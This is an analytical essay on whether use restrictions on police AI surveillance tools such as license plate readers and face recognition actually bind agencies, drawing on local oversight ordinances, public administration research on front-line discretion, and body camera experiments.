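# Do Use Restrictions on Government AI Bind the Agencies That Operate It?

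## Use restrictions, surveillance ordinances and the ways a rule can be enforced

A use restriction is a rule that lets a government agency have a technology but limits why, on whom or under what circumstances the agency may use it. In the United States, many such rules cover police surveillance tools that rely on artificial intelligence, such as license plate readers and facial recognition software.

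Washington State's face recognition law, for example, lets a public agency adopt the technology after it gives public notice, holds at least three community meetings and writes an accountability report. But officers may not run a search on a sketch or treat a match as the only basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion that US law requires for an arrest. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), a survey of local and state surveillance laws, describes these terms.

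A detective in Washington who has only a sketch may well be able to upload it to face recognition software and get back a list of names, because the software will try to compare any image. The detective might hold back out of respect for the rule or fear of being found out. Is that enough to prevent such searches when nothing in the software blocks them and nobody outside the department checks?

### Where a rule can break

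A plate reader is a camera, mounted on a pole or a patrol car, with software that converts the license plates in its images into text. The system stores the text with the time and place, usually with a photograph of the car. It can check each new plate against a "hot list" of stolen or wanted cars and alert an officer within seconds. An officer can also look up a plate weeks later to see where the cameras recorded that car, for as long as the agency keeps the data. Before running a search, the officer typically enters a purpose or case number in a "reason field", and the system logs the search.

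Agencies can open their databases to one another, so that an officer in another state can search local cameras. The ACLU of Massachusetts, in *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* (2026), objects to the nationwide sharing model of Flock Safety, a large plate reader company, because it lets police across the country track Massachusetts drivers without a warrant. (The ACLU, the American Civil Liberties Union, campaigns for surveillance laws, and its branches supply a good deal of the writing about them.)

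A limit on license plate searches can fail in several ways. An officer can look up a former partner's car and type "investigation" as the reason. An officer can run a search as a favor for an agency that the rule bars from searching. Or the city's own officers can follow the rule while an outside department searches data from the same cameras for a purpose the city forbids.

In a face recognition search, an officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for a gallery of known faces, such as booking or driver's license photos, and returns a ranked list of the closest candidates. A person then decides whether any candidate is the person in the picture. Unless the agency sets a minimum similarity score, the software returns a list even when that person is not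 in the gallery.

A face recognition rule can be broken when an officer uploads an image, as with the sketch, or after the search is finished. If the law forbids an arrest based on a match alone, the breach happens when a detective writes up the case, and no search log will show how heavily the arrest relied on the match. An officer whose department has no face recognition can also ask a neighboring department to run the picture.

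City staff do not always think of these tools as AI. Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, report that the Seattle employees who carried out the city's surveillance ordinance did not consider any of the listed technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read characters or recognize faces. The staff focused on data collection and privacy. The laws take a roughly similar approach, since they regulate "surveillance technology" and cover AI as part of it.

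### Four kinds of rule

Some rules require approval before purchase. The ACLU's (2021) model bill for cities requires a vote of the local legislature for steps that include applying for a grant, buying or borrowing a tool, and putting an existing tool to a new use. Breaches of such a rule tend to leave a record, because somebody signs a contract or pays an invoice.

Use restrictions in the strict sense limit the purposes for which an agency may use a tool, and they are much harder to police from outside. Examples include Washington's rule on sketches and a rule in Davis, California, that requires officers to get a warrant before they use Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. Under many of these limits, the forbidden act looks just like the permitted one. A license plate search is lawful if the car figures in a robbery case and unlawful if it belongs to the officer's ex-wife,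 but the database returns the same result either way.

Many bans have exceptions that can make them harder to enforce than a complete ban, under which any use is a breach. DeGroff and Cahn tabulated 13 bans on government face recognition, 12 local and one statewide, and seven of them let police use a result from a third party, such as a federal agency or a private business. Several apply the exception only if the police did not ask for the result. Enforcing those bans depends partly on establishing whether an officer asked for a search, which can be as hard as establishing why an officer ran one.

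The weakest kind of rule is a duty to report. New York City's 2020 law requires the police to publish a use policy for each surveillance tool and to report every year, but it does not let the city council reject a tool.

### Four ways to enforce one

Under self-reporting, only the agency tells others whether it followed the rules, usually in an annual report to the council. Under internal supervision, a sergeant, an audit unit or a compliance officer checks how staff use the system before the agency reports. New Orleans, for example, requires its police to designate a data protection officer to ensure that the department complies with the city's surveillance law. Both arrangements keep the evidence inside the department.

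An independent monitor is a body outside the agency with the authority and the access to check how the agency uses the system. Cities often grant the authority without securing the access. In May 2021 an Oakland city council committee ordered the police to give the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, the best-known such monitor, reports and audits on plate readers, including which outside agencies could see the data. By August the police had again failed to produce all the documents, The Oaklandside (2021) reported. Cleveland's Community Police Commission has final authority over police policies, according to Signal Cleveland, a local news outlet. That authority gives it control over the wording of a rule, but a body with such control may still never see a search log.

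A technical control is a feature of the system that blocks, conditions or automatically flags a use. A license plate database might block searches that lack a valid case number, or all searches from another state. A reason field that accepts any text hardly counts, because it records what the officer typed and lets the search proceed. A log likewise just records searches, so it helps enforce a rule only if somebody reads it, and it matters a good deal who does.

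### How the ordinances spread

An oversight ordinance is a city or county law that requires disclosure, approval and reporting for surveillance technology. Seattle passed the earliest in 2013, according to *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (Fidler, 2020), a comparison of 14 local laws. Seattle's law covered hardware but not software, and it had no enforcement provisions. In 2016 the press revealed that Seattle police had acquired Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media, without informing any of the parties that city law required them to inform. The city rewrote the ordinance in 2017.

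The ACLU's California affiliates drafted a model ordinance in 2014, and Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, passed the first law of that type in 2016, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The campaign then went national under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. Oakland passed its ordinance in 2018. San Francisco followed in 2019 and combined its ordinance with the first city ban on face recognition. New York passed its law in the summer of 2020, after the protests over the murder of George Floyd. San Diego passed its ordinance in 2022. Two years earlier it had shut down a network of "smart streetlights" after police used the data in 175 criminal investigations without a warrant, according to *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, a guide by the campaign group Restore the Fourth.

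The laws are still spreading. Twenty-six jurisdictions had them in March 2026, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance* (2026). In September, Cincinnati's council adopted a motion for guidelines on plate readers, cameras and drones (Steffen, *City council is looking to restrict surveillance technology in Cincinnati. Here's how*, 2026). Quincy, Massachusetts, approved an ordinance in November, according to Boston 25 News' *Quincy approves new rules for surveillance cameras, license plate readers* (2026).

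Oakland's procedure, which Fidler sets out because many regard it as the gold standard, runs like this:

1. A department that wants to seek money for a tool, acquire one or use one in a new way notifies the Privacy Advisory Commission.
2. The department writes an impact report and a use policy, the document that states what it may do with the tool.
3. The commission reviews both and votes on a recommendation.
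4. The city council decides at a public hearing. If it approves, it adopts the use policy by resolution.
5. Each year the department reports on its use of the tool. The commission can ask for more information and recommend changes to the council.

The council may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that a less harmful alternative would not be adequate. In a city without a commission, the council also performs the commission's duties.

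The police department drafts the use policy and writes the annual report. Fidler points out that in federal regulation, by contrast, the regulator normally writes the rules for the regulated party. A council can send a draft back, and some do, but its review starts from the department's own account of its needs.

### What the texts cover and leave out

Fidler's comparison describes the laws as of August 2020. *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, which Rebecca Williams wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center in April 2021, covers 16 laws. The two largely agree on what the laws contain, but Fidler was encouraged, while Williams looked for gaps.

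Police exemptions are the largest of these gaps. Only four of the 16 laws Williams examined applied to every department without exceptions for certain law enforcement technologies and investigations. Many definitions of surveillance technology also excluded cameras attached to government property, which could exempt many of the cameras a city owns. Fourteen of the laws made exceptions for particular situations, such as emergencies, large events and technical patches. Emergency exceptions vary widely. San Francisco's requires imminent danger of death or serious injury, while some cities include damage to property, which EFF warns police could invoke at any large protest. The village of Yellow Springs, Ohio, limits emergency use to four days.

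Federal acquisitions matter because police departments can get equipment through federal grants or loans that never go before the council. Fidler found that disputes over such grants prompted many of the local laws. Ten of the 14 laws in that comparison mention federal funding, and Madison, Wisconsin, has a lighter review for it. Williams counted four of 16 laws that left out federal acquisitions.

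The ordinances also differ in whether citizens may sue over violations. In Fidler's account, four places (Oakland, Cambridge, Somerville and Lawrence) gave citizens a broad right to sue. Five more gave a limited right, which typically requires the citizen to notify the city first and give it time, such as 90 days, to fix the problem. EFF objects that this invites an agency to ignore the law until somebody threatens a suit. Four places had no provision for citizen suits, and Palo Alto expressly ruled them out. Councils argued over this clause more than any other. Cambridge's first draft included a right to sue, later drafts removed it and then restored it with conditions, and the final law dropped the conditions.

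Penalties for individual employees are rarer. Santa Clara County and Davis made intentional violations a misdemeanor. Oakland's council replaced a proposed misdemeanor with workplace discipline, and San Francisco removed its proposed misdemeanor at the last reading without replacing it.

All these counts are more than five years old. Since then, cities have amended their laws, and at least ten more jurisdictions have passed similar ones. According to Fidler, critics of Seattle's rewritten law complained that it did not address data sharing between agencies. That omission looks serious now that a plate reader network can span the country.

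### What it means for a rule to bind

Here, a rule binds an agency if it changes how officers act and if, when they break it, someone finds the breach and consequences follow.

In a companion essay, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (2020), Fidler classed seven of the 14 places as active and four as inactive. (Two laws were too new to judge, and Nashville's status was unclear.) A place counted as active if it had approved tools or policies, demanded revisions or received annual reports, and Fidler concluded from this that most cities were adhering to their ordinances. But these criteria cover only whether cities followed the procedure. A city could approve every policy and file every report on time while its officers ran forbidden searches every day, and it would still count as active. Williams found 2020 annual reports for only five of the 15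 jurisdictions that required them, and no readily available evidence on how often, if ever, anyone had used the penalties.

Some critics think the paperwork does harm. Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, takes seriously the criticism that these laws give police a procedure to complete and then cite in response to complaints, but still wants advocates to use them. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that agencies turn public input into meeting counts and compliance records and filter out the demands that would constrain them most, such as a demand not to deploy a tool at all. Their evidence is a close reading of 22 documents from Pittsburgh's Allegheny County, Detroit and Oakland, which can show what officials did with objections on paper but not how officers used a tool afterwards. They treat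 Oakland as a partial exception to this pattern.

In some cases, a law did change what an agency did. Berkeley's city manager tried to acquire CycloMedia, which takes panoramic pictures of city streets, without going through the ordinance, and the mayor and several council members forced the purchase back into the required process. In Somerville, Restore the Fourth reports, police withdrew requests for plate readers and a video analysis tool after the council pushed back. The group campaigns for these laws, so it has a reason to pick favorable examples, but the examples are plausible. All of them concern acquiring a tool. A council can hold up a purchase because it knows about the request, but it has no comparable view of the searches officers run once they have the tool.

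In these comparisons, a pair of figures from Fidler comes closest to being evidence about use. Oakland police reported using their stingray, a device that imitates a cell tower to locate phones, three times in 2017, each time in a homicide investigation. Baltimore's 2014 log ran to more than 30 pages, and only about 14 percent of the uses related to homicides. Fidler takes this as a hopeful sign and concedes that the two cities differ in many ways. It is hopeful, but the Oakland police reported their own number, and it doesn't show how often they would have used the device without the ordinance.

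## What research on front-line discretion predicts

Scholars of public administration have studied the gap between rules and what staff do with them for about fifty years. The classic studies cover welfare offices, housing agencies and hospitals, and were written long before cities bought license plate readers. They still give reasons to expect use restrictions to fail in ways specific enough to check against search logs and audits.

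### How small chances of failure multiply

The best-known study of the gap is also set in Oakland. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984), first published in 1973, follows a project of the Economic Development Administration, a federal agency. Under the plan, the agency would pay for a hangar and a terminal, a private company would lease the terminal and expand, and the expansion would bring permanent jobs for minority workers. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole 2011), a retrospective on the book, recounts that the money was available, local officials seemed to support the project and there was little conflict. Yet several years later, almost nothing had happened on the ground.

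Pressman and Wildavsky blamed causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to approve one thing or another, and their agreements had to last. In their model, if a project needs *n* approvals and each participant independently approves with probability *p*, the chance of getting every approval is *pⁿ*. If no participant is hostile and each approves 95 times out of 100, a project that needs ten approvals gets them all about 60 percent of the time. The chance is just under half with 14 approvals and 36 percent with 20.

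An oversight ordinance turns this arithmetic to its own purpose, because each hearing and vote is another point at which a purchase can stall. But the same arithmetic works against a limit on use, since enforcing the limit also takes a chain of steps. Take the officer who looks up an ex-wife's car, and some invented numbers:

- The log entry contains something that looks wrong: 50 percent.
- The entry falls in the sample that a supervisor reads: 5 percent.
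- The supervisor recognizes it as a breach: 50 percent.
- The supervisor reports it: 80 percent.
- The department does something about it: 50 percent.

The product of these probabilities is half a percent, or one forbidden search in 200. Reading every entry instead of one in 20 would raise it to 10 percent, while making any other single step certain would at most double the half percent.

If the risk from each search were independent, an officer who runs a hundred such searches would face about a 39 percent chance that at least one has consequences. The risks probably aren't independent, because the same officer types the same uninformative reason each time and the same supervisor reads it in the same way. A hundred searches may therefore be hardly riskier than one.

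Critics also attacked the original model's assumption that the steps are independent. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the model's result depends on its assumptions, that its probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case. O'Toole remarks that the book fitted its theory to a gripping story after the fact. The model is therefore useful not for forecasting how often a rule will fail but for finding the weak link, which in the example is the share of searches that anybody reads.

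### Why staff end up making the policy

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is about police officers, teachers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and others who deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over the benefits or penalties people receive. Lipsky argued that their decisions, routines and shortcuts add up to the agency's real policy, whatever the legislature wrote.

The argument rests on working conditions. Staff have too many cases and too little time, their agencies' goals are vague or conflicting, and managers can hardly measure whether anyone is meeting them. In one court that Lipsky mentions, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Staff cope by simplifying their work, sometimes in ways that break the rules. They pay attention to the parts of agency policy that carry serious penalties, and those parts have to be few because an agency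 can't make everything a priority.

Writing more rules does not necessarily help. Lipsky noted that welfare regulations were so extensive and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones, and that the law defines so many offenses that police officers have to choose which to enforce. The surveillance ordinances create a similar problem, because a detective who works with several tools has to remember a separate use policy for each.

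Supervisors cannot simply order their staff to comply. They are judged on results their staff produce, they see little of the work, and civil service rules make it hard to fire or demote anyone. Staff can also retaliate. Officers who dislike a captain can refuse to make vice arrests, or enforce parking rules so strictly that the public complains. Lipsky gives a more serious example, in which supervisors overlook some brutality, against official policy, because they need officers who are willing to risk assault. A sergeant who audits searches has to question the same detectives who clear the unit's cases, and overlooking a vague reason for a search is a much smaller concession than overlooking brutality.

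Lipsky's account of Boston's public housing shows how staff can defeat a rule without openly breaking it. In December 1968, under federal pressure to integrate its projects, the Boston Housing Authority adopted the "1-2-3 rule". Staff had to offer each applicant places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and an applicant who refused those offers went to the bottom of the waiting list. The rule was meant to take the choice away from staff. Many employees objected to sending people to projects where they did not want to live, and they particularly wanted to look after their traditional favorites, elderly poor whites.

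The rule allowed exceptions, and staff read them generously. They told favored applicants how to get their cases treated as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely. Files went missing, so a clerk could help an applicant just by finding their file. Project managers failed to report vacancies to the central office, or showed unwanted applicants only the unattractive or unsafe apartments. The integration plan did not work. The office had too many applications for anyone to run proper controls, so very little of this would have stood out as a violation.

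Officers searching a plate database are freer than Lipsky's clerks in one way but easier to constrain in another. A housing applicant is at the counter and may complain, while a driver doesn't know an officer has looked up their plate and so can't object. But Lipsky thought discretion would survive mainly because the work is too complicated for fixed instructions and requires a response to the person in front of you. Typing in a plate number is simple and requires no such response. Software can check for a valid case number, though it can't tell whether the case justifies the search.

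### Where discretion goes when software takes over

Lipsky wrote before agencies used software to apply their rules. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued that such software moves discretion from front-line workers to the people who configure the system. If a program calculates a benefit, the caseworker has little left to decide, but someone had to decide how the program would treat an irregular income or a missing form.

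Other scholars disagree about how much discretion the front line loses. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, review a long debate over whether information technology curtails discretion or expands it by giving staff better information. They report a consensus that the effect depends heavily on the task, with staff losing discretion in routine work and possibly gaining some in complicated cases. They argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an agency, drawing on Michel Crozier's older theory of bureaucracy, in which rigid rules push discretion into whatever areas remain uncertain. Their paper is conceptual and relies on cases chosen to illustrate it, so it supports the idea that discretion moves but does not show how much.

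The discretion that a patrol officer loses in a plate reader network could pass to quite a few other people. An administrator may decide which outside agencies can search the cameras, which fields an officer must fill in and who may bypass a block in an emergency. The vendor decides which of those settings exist. An ordinary use policy may include little about who can change them.

Goldsmith and Yang also cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar of subsidy allocation in the Netherlands, where a computer system monitored the staff who made the decisions. The system recorded each decision but not how much discretion went into it. A search log likewise does not record what the officer was weighing.

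### Three predictions

Officers will come to give only the minimum reason the system accepts. Filling in a reason field takes time away from the case, and under ordinary conditions nobody reads the result. The overloaded staff Lipsky describes would do the least that lets them continue. Officers will tend to type a single word if the field accepts any text, and will sooner or later reuse an old number or make one up if it requires a number in a certain format. Published search logs can test this prediction directly. It fails if officers routinely give specific, checkable reasons even where the software would accept less.

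One-word reasons in a search log remove the evidence that would distinguish proper searches from improper ones, which lowers every later probability in the chain. A log full of them would not show that the searches were improper, because typing "investigation" saves an officer just as much time whether or not there is a good reason for the search.

When a rule relies on the operator to report its own violations, few will be reported. The department has to look for breaches, recognize them and report them to the council, and it has a reason not to at each step. Lipsky observed that managers care about results and costs, and about how the work is done only where it exposes them to criticism. An annual report that lists violations exposes them to such criticism.

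A department that follows the rules would also report few breaches, so a low count alone can't show whether the prediction holds. An outside reviewer can test it by examining the same system over the same period. If the reviewer finds about as many breaches as the department reported, self-reporting worked and the prediction is wrong for that department. If the reviewer finds many more, the reports were low because the department didn't look for breaches or didn't report the ones it found.

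Technical controls will move discretion to administrators and emergency overrides. This prediction follows from Bovens and Zouridis, and Boston housing staff did something similar before digital systems when they suddenly began reporting more emergencies. When a city blocks a category of search, some officers will stop running those searches, while others will pick a different category from the menu, use the override or ask a colleague in a department that has no block. A test would compare the use of those routes before and after the block, and look at who changed the settings and how often. The prediction fails if forbidden searches drop and use of the other routes does not rise.

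Moving discretion from officers to administrators can still be an improvement, because a city can watch three administrators more easily than 600 officers, and a change to a setting can leave a record of who made it. But each administrator's decision carries more risk, since opening the database to the wrong agency exposes every driver in it, while an officer's bad search exposes one.

### Officers and the machine's advice

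Few studies have directly observed police using these tools, and the best-known one concerns a different failure from those above. Fussey and Murray studied London's trials of live face recognition. Cameras scan the faces of people walking past, software compares them with a watchlist, and officers decide whether a match is good enough to act on. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reports their finding that officers judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

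If 20 of every 100 matches are right, officers who accept matches at three times that rate accept 60, and at least 40 of those are wrong. The officers in the London trials did not have to follow the software, and their job was to catch its mistakes. A rule that calls a match "only a lead" relies on the same kind of skepticism from a detective looking at a ranked list of faces. The error rate may not carry over, because the London officers made quick decisions about passers-by and a detective at a desk has more time, though that time helps only if the detective uses it to question the match.

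Staff do not always defer to software. Brayne and Christin (2021) wrote about resistance to algorithmic tools among police officers and in the courts, and Goldsmith and Yang place their work in a literature that deals mostly with "felt" discretion, meaning how much freedom staff think they have. Felt discretion differs from how often staff break rules, since an officer who feels constrained by a system may still run any search they like.

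### Does a person in the loop protect anyone?

Green used the London result as part of a larger case against a popular safeguard, requiring a person to oversee an algorithm's recommendations. The paper surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Washington's face recognition law is one of the seven because it requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

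Green argues that all of these depend on people being able to tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, which they mostly cannot do. A ban on purely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a person who rubber-stamps the output, and giving that person real discretion does not help much. People tend to defer to automated systems, which psychologists call automation bias, and when they do overrule the advice they often make things worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions regularly detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

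The laws that call for "meaningful" review do not define the term. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, but in experiments, explanations led people to trust its recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias only somewhat.

Green argues that if human review doesn't catch errors, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe and puts the blame on whoever operated it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the operators. So did the police chief, whose department had decided to use the system and who had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

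This research applies fully to rules about what officers may do with a face recognition match, where the officer has to resist a suggestion. It applies much less to limits on purpose. When an officer looks up an ex-partner's plate, the software hasn't recommended anything, and following the rule takes restraint more than judgment. An officer can be poor at spotting false matches and still be scrupulous about never running a personal search.

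Green acknowledges an exception to the argument, even in the settings it covers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm helps child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and an evaluation found that staff managed to override many of its errors. The county does more than tell staff to use their judgment. It trains them and requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This is only one agency, and Green contrasts it with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgments worse. Still, the Allegheny case shows that people don't always fail to correct an algorithm, and Green calls how much their oversight can improve an open empirical question. One promising method is to have people write down their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. Similarly, a face recognition unit could have an examiner compare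 photographs without knowing how the software ranked them.

Some of the evidence also depends on what counts as a mistake. A judge who detains someone the algorithm would release may know something the algorithm leaves out, and Green agrees that these tools omit things that matter. It is hard to defend the racial differences at equal risk scores this way.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it promises works, and to wait for public review and approval of the justification before using the algorithm. Oakland's procedure already requires much of this, but not the evidence about human oversight. A council could easily add that requirement. For example, it might refuse to approve face recognition until the police department shows, in a test with known answers, how often its examiners reject false matches. The council would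 then know whether the staff can follow the rule, but not whether they follow it in their daily work.

### When breaking the rule is the right thing to do

Discretion can weaken rules, but many people think it is worth having. Green, drawing partly on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, gives the main reasons: public policies have ambiguous and conflicting goals, no rule anticipates every situation, and people want officials to respond to their circumstances. Zacka admits that relying on the morality of individual officials also makes people uneasy.

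Lipsky gives the best examples. Veterans' hospitals in the United States could not treat patients who did not need a hospital bed, except for tests and other care before an expected admission. Doctors who thought patients needed outpatient treatment seem to have falsely classified them as awaiting admission, and few were ever admitted. The hospitals then introduced a program that allowed outpatient care. In its first five months at one hospital, the program took in 148 patients, including 51 who moved directly from the pre-admission category, which fell from 122 patients to 73.

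The doctors' false records got sick people treated. Something similar happened in New York after the state imposed mandatory life sentences for some drug sales. A district attorney, Richard Kuh, brought lesser charges against people such as methadone patients who occasionally sold a dose, to spare them the penalty. Newspaper editorials praised him for it.

In the hospital case, much of the misuse stopped once the rule allowed what the doctors had already been doing. Similarly, if search logs show that officers keep using an emergency override for, say, missing children, a city should check whether its policy makes such searches too hard before it concludes that the officers are dishonest. The fix might be to add a permitted purpose, which would also make the remaining overrides easier to check because there would be fewer of them.

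But the Boston clerks also broke a rule out of sympathy for the people they served, and the result was segregated housing. Officials use discretion to protect the people they are inclined to protect. The doctors and the district attorney bent the rules for a patient or defendant they were dealing with directly. In a plate search, the suspect is elsewhere or the driver doesn't know about the search, so the officer's sympathy naturally goes to the victim or the colleague who asked for help. Discretion over surveillance tools is therefore less likely to produce mercy than discretion at a welfare counter. It can still produce restraint that no written rule requires, as when a detective decides that a minor theft doesn't justify examining a month of someone's movements.

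Professional norms may lead staff to follow a rule even when nobody is watching, because they accept it as part of doing the job properly. This is consistent with Lipsky's theory, in which workers mostly accept their superiors' authority and the norms of an occupation shape what its members do. Formal penalties also matter in his theory, because they are a burden for managers to impose but also hurt workers, who try to avoid them. However, Goldsmith and Yang cite several studies in which front-line staff with too little discretion became less willing to carry out a policy. An officer who feels insulted by having to fill in a reason field may put less thought into it than one who thinks the limit is sensible.

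The norms, however, belong to the occupation. The people on whom police use their powers have not chosen to deal with them, and in Lipsky's account their opinions matter less to staff than those of colleagues. Such norms should work fairly well against searches that other officers would find shameful, such as tracking an ex-wife, but badly against those they would find generous, such as a quick lookup for a department in another state that the city's rules shut out. If that is right, the violations in the logs will lean heavily toward favors for other agencies, and officers will often have typed the reason openly, seeing nothing to hide.

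## Experiments on rules that officers can choose to follow

Suppose a plate reader log shows 30 forbidden searches in a year. Under a looser rule or no rule, officers could have run 30 or 3,000, and the log doesn't show which. Oakland's three stingray uses in 2017 raise the same problem. To learn what a rule does, researchers have to compare officers who work under it with similar officers who don't. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups similar, so that any difference in behavior probably comes from the rule.

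Researchers have run experiments of this kind, and studies that come close, on police body cameras, hospital records and bail decisions. None of the studies tests a limit on what police may use an AI system for, but in nearly all of them people could ignore their instructions in practice, as an officer at a license plate search screen can.

### Who turns the camera on

Police officers usually have to switch on their body cameras themselves. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, analyzed ten randomized trials in eight police departments with 2,122 patrol officers. Each week the researchers randomly chose which shifts would have cameras. On those shifts, officers had to start recording as soon as they got out of the car for any interaction with the public, and tell people they were being recorded. They had to keep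 the camera on until the situation calmed down or the suspect was in custody. There were a few exceptions, such as serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants. On all other shifts, officers were supposed to leave the cameras behind.

Averaged over the ten trials, cameras made no detectable difference to how often officers used force, which the researchers defined as physical restraint beyond handcuffing. But results varied across sites more than chance would easily explain, so the researchers used departments' reports and camera data to group the sites by whether officers had followed the protocol. A minute of footage from a no-camera shift counted as a breach, as did a camera shift with no footage.

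| What happened to the protocol | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with no-camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers followed it on all shifts | 3 | 160 | 37 percent lower |
| Officers chose when to record on camera shifts, but left cameras off on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71 percent higher |
| Officers used their discretion on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

Every department had agreed to the protocol in advance, yet fewer than 8 percent of the officers worked at a site that followed it. At the other seven sites, the departments told the researchers that they had let officers use their discretion, so the rule failed there because commanders had relaxed it, not because officers were secretly breaking it. Two of the three sites that followed the protocol had only 22 and 23 front-line officers, and a supervisor can probably keep track of that many people without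 any special system.

The comparison between these groups is much weaker evidence than the trials. The trials randomized which shifts had cameras, but not which departments followed the protocol. A department that can hold its officers to a demanding rule for months may also train them better or supervise them more closely, and cameras might have reduced force there for those reasons. The researchers planned the grouping before they ran the analysis, which reduces the risk that they chose it to fit the results, but with three sites in a group, one unusual department can still change the result.

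It's also unclear why force rose where officers chose when to record. Ariel and colleagues suggest that officers switched cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, and that this may have made people more aggressive. Late activation can't explain the increase by itself, since random assignment should have given shifts with and without cameras about the same number of violent encounters. The figures come from officers' own reports, and the researchers assumed that officers left out incidents equally often on both kinds of shift. But an officer who knows that footage exists has a stronger reason to report an incident. Some of the increase could therefore come from better reporting. If so, cameras may have reduced force at the three compliant sites by more than 37 percent.

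### Mandatory and permissive rules

Police in Mesa, Arizona, changed their rule for activating body cameras in the middle of a study, so the same 50 officers worked under both versions. From late 2012, the policy directed them to "make every effort" to record calls and public contacts "when practical". From April 24, 2013, they could record when they thought it appropriate. The Mesa Police Department's *On-Officer Body Camera Field Study* reports that the officers' monthly video files fell 42 percent under the new rule, from 2,327 to 1,353. The department's evaluators recommended going back to the original rule.

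Over the whole study, officers who had volunteered for a camera averaged 71 files a month, while those whose commanders had picked them averaged 28. Jacob Young, one of the researchers who worked with the department, told state legislators that officers who had not volunteered were three times as likely as volunteers to stop recording once the rule became permissive (ASU News, *ASU criminology professor briefs lawmakers on impact of police officer-worn video cameras*, 2015). The permissive rule seems to have left much of the recording to officers who already liked the cameras.

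No camera officers in Mesa stayed on the old rule for comparison, so some of the drop could reflect the cameras' novelty wearing off. The department also counted files, not the share of encounters that officers recorded. *The impact of on-officer video cameras on police–citizen contacts* (Ready and Young, 2015) found that contacts were more likely to end in an arrest during the permissive period, which suggests the two periods may have differed in other ways. Ready told KJZZ (2016), a local radio station, that officers did not always activate their cameras under the mandatory rule.

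Neighboring Phoenix replaced one mandatory rule with another. Until February 2018, officers had to start recording when they made contact with a member of the public. After that, they had to start when they mobilized for a call. *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 146,000 incidents and found that officers recorded 40 percent of them under the old rule and 73 percent under the new one. In an earlier Phoenix pilot, activation was under 30 percent overall and ranged from 6 to 48 percent depending on the type of call, according to the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance (2015).

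Both Phoenix rules were compulsory, but the later one left officers less to judge. Setting off for a call is a clear event that comes before an officer has to deal with an angry person. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because activation had already risen about as much after the department announced the change, six months before the new rule took effect. Perhaps officers responded to managers' attention to the subject. Activation also varied by precinct, which suggests that colleagues' habits mattered. Katz and colleagues caution against reading their results as causal or applying them to other departments.

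Even under the stricter rule, more than a quarter of incidents went unrecorded. Some newer cameras start automatically when an officer draws a weapon, so the officer doesn't decide whether to record at that point.

Officers in the Mesa Police Department were supposed to attach a report number and a storage category to each video, but an early review found that more than 60 percent of the files lacked one or the other. After more training, the department asked officers to tick a box, notify the dispatcher and create an evidence voucher for each video. Officers resisted heavily because they thought the extra steps were unreasonable. Finally, the department worked with the video storage company on software that used dispatch records to determine which call an officer was on and filled in the report number automatically.

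This roughly matches the prediction that officers will give only the minimum reason a search system accepts. Mesa's system accepted a blank case number, and officers mostly left it blank. They had little to hide, since the missing numbers made their own evidence harder to find. A plate database could take case numbers from dispatch records in the same way when a patrol officer is on a call, but that would not help with a detective working on an old case at a desk.

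### Being told that somebody noticed

A camera also monitors the officer who wears it. In Mesa, Ready and Young compared 50 camera officers with 50 others of similar age, race and gender. Camera officers reported a stop-and-frisk in 6 percent of their contacts with the public, compared with 11 percent for the other officers. But they issued citations in 34 percent of contacts, compared with 14 percent. Ready and Young think camera officers wrote more tickets because they feared a reprimand if the video showed a violation they hadn't ticketed. If so, the camera made officers more careful about stops but less willing to let a minor offense go. The evidence is only suggestive, because half of the camera officers had volunteered and the researchers did not assign the comparison group at random.

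Making officers' cameras more noticeable may add little to their effect. In a later randomized trial, officers already knew they were wearing cameras, but some of the cameras also had a conspicuous sticker reading "VIDEO & AUDIO", meant to make both officers and the public behave better. According to Police1, a trade site for police, the result challenges the assumption that more visible cameras will further reduce force.

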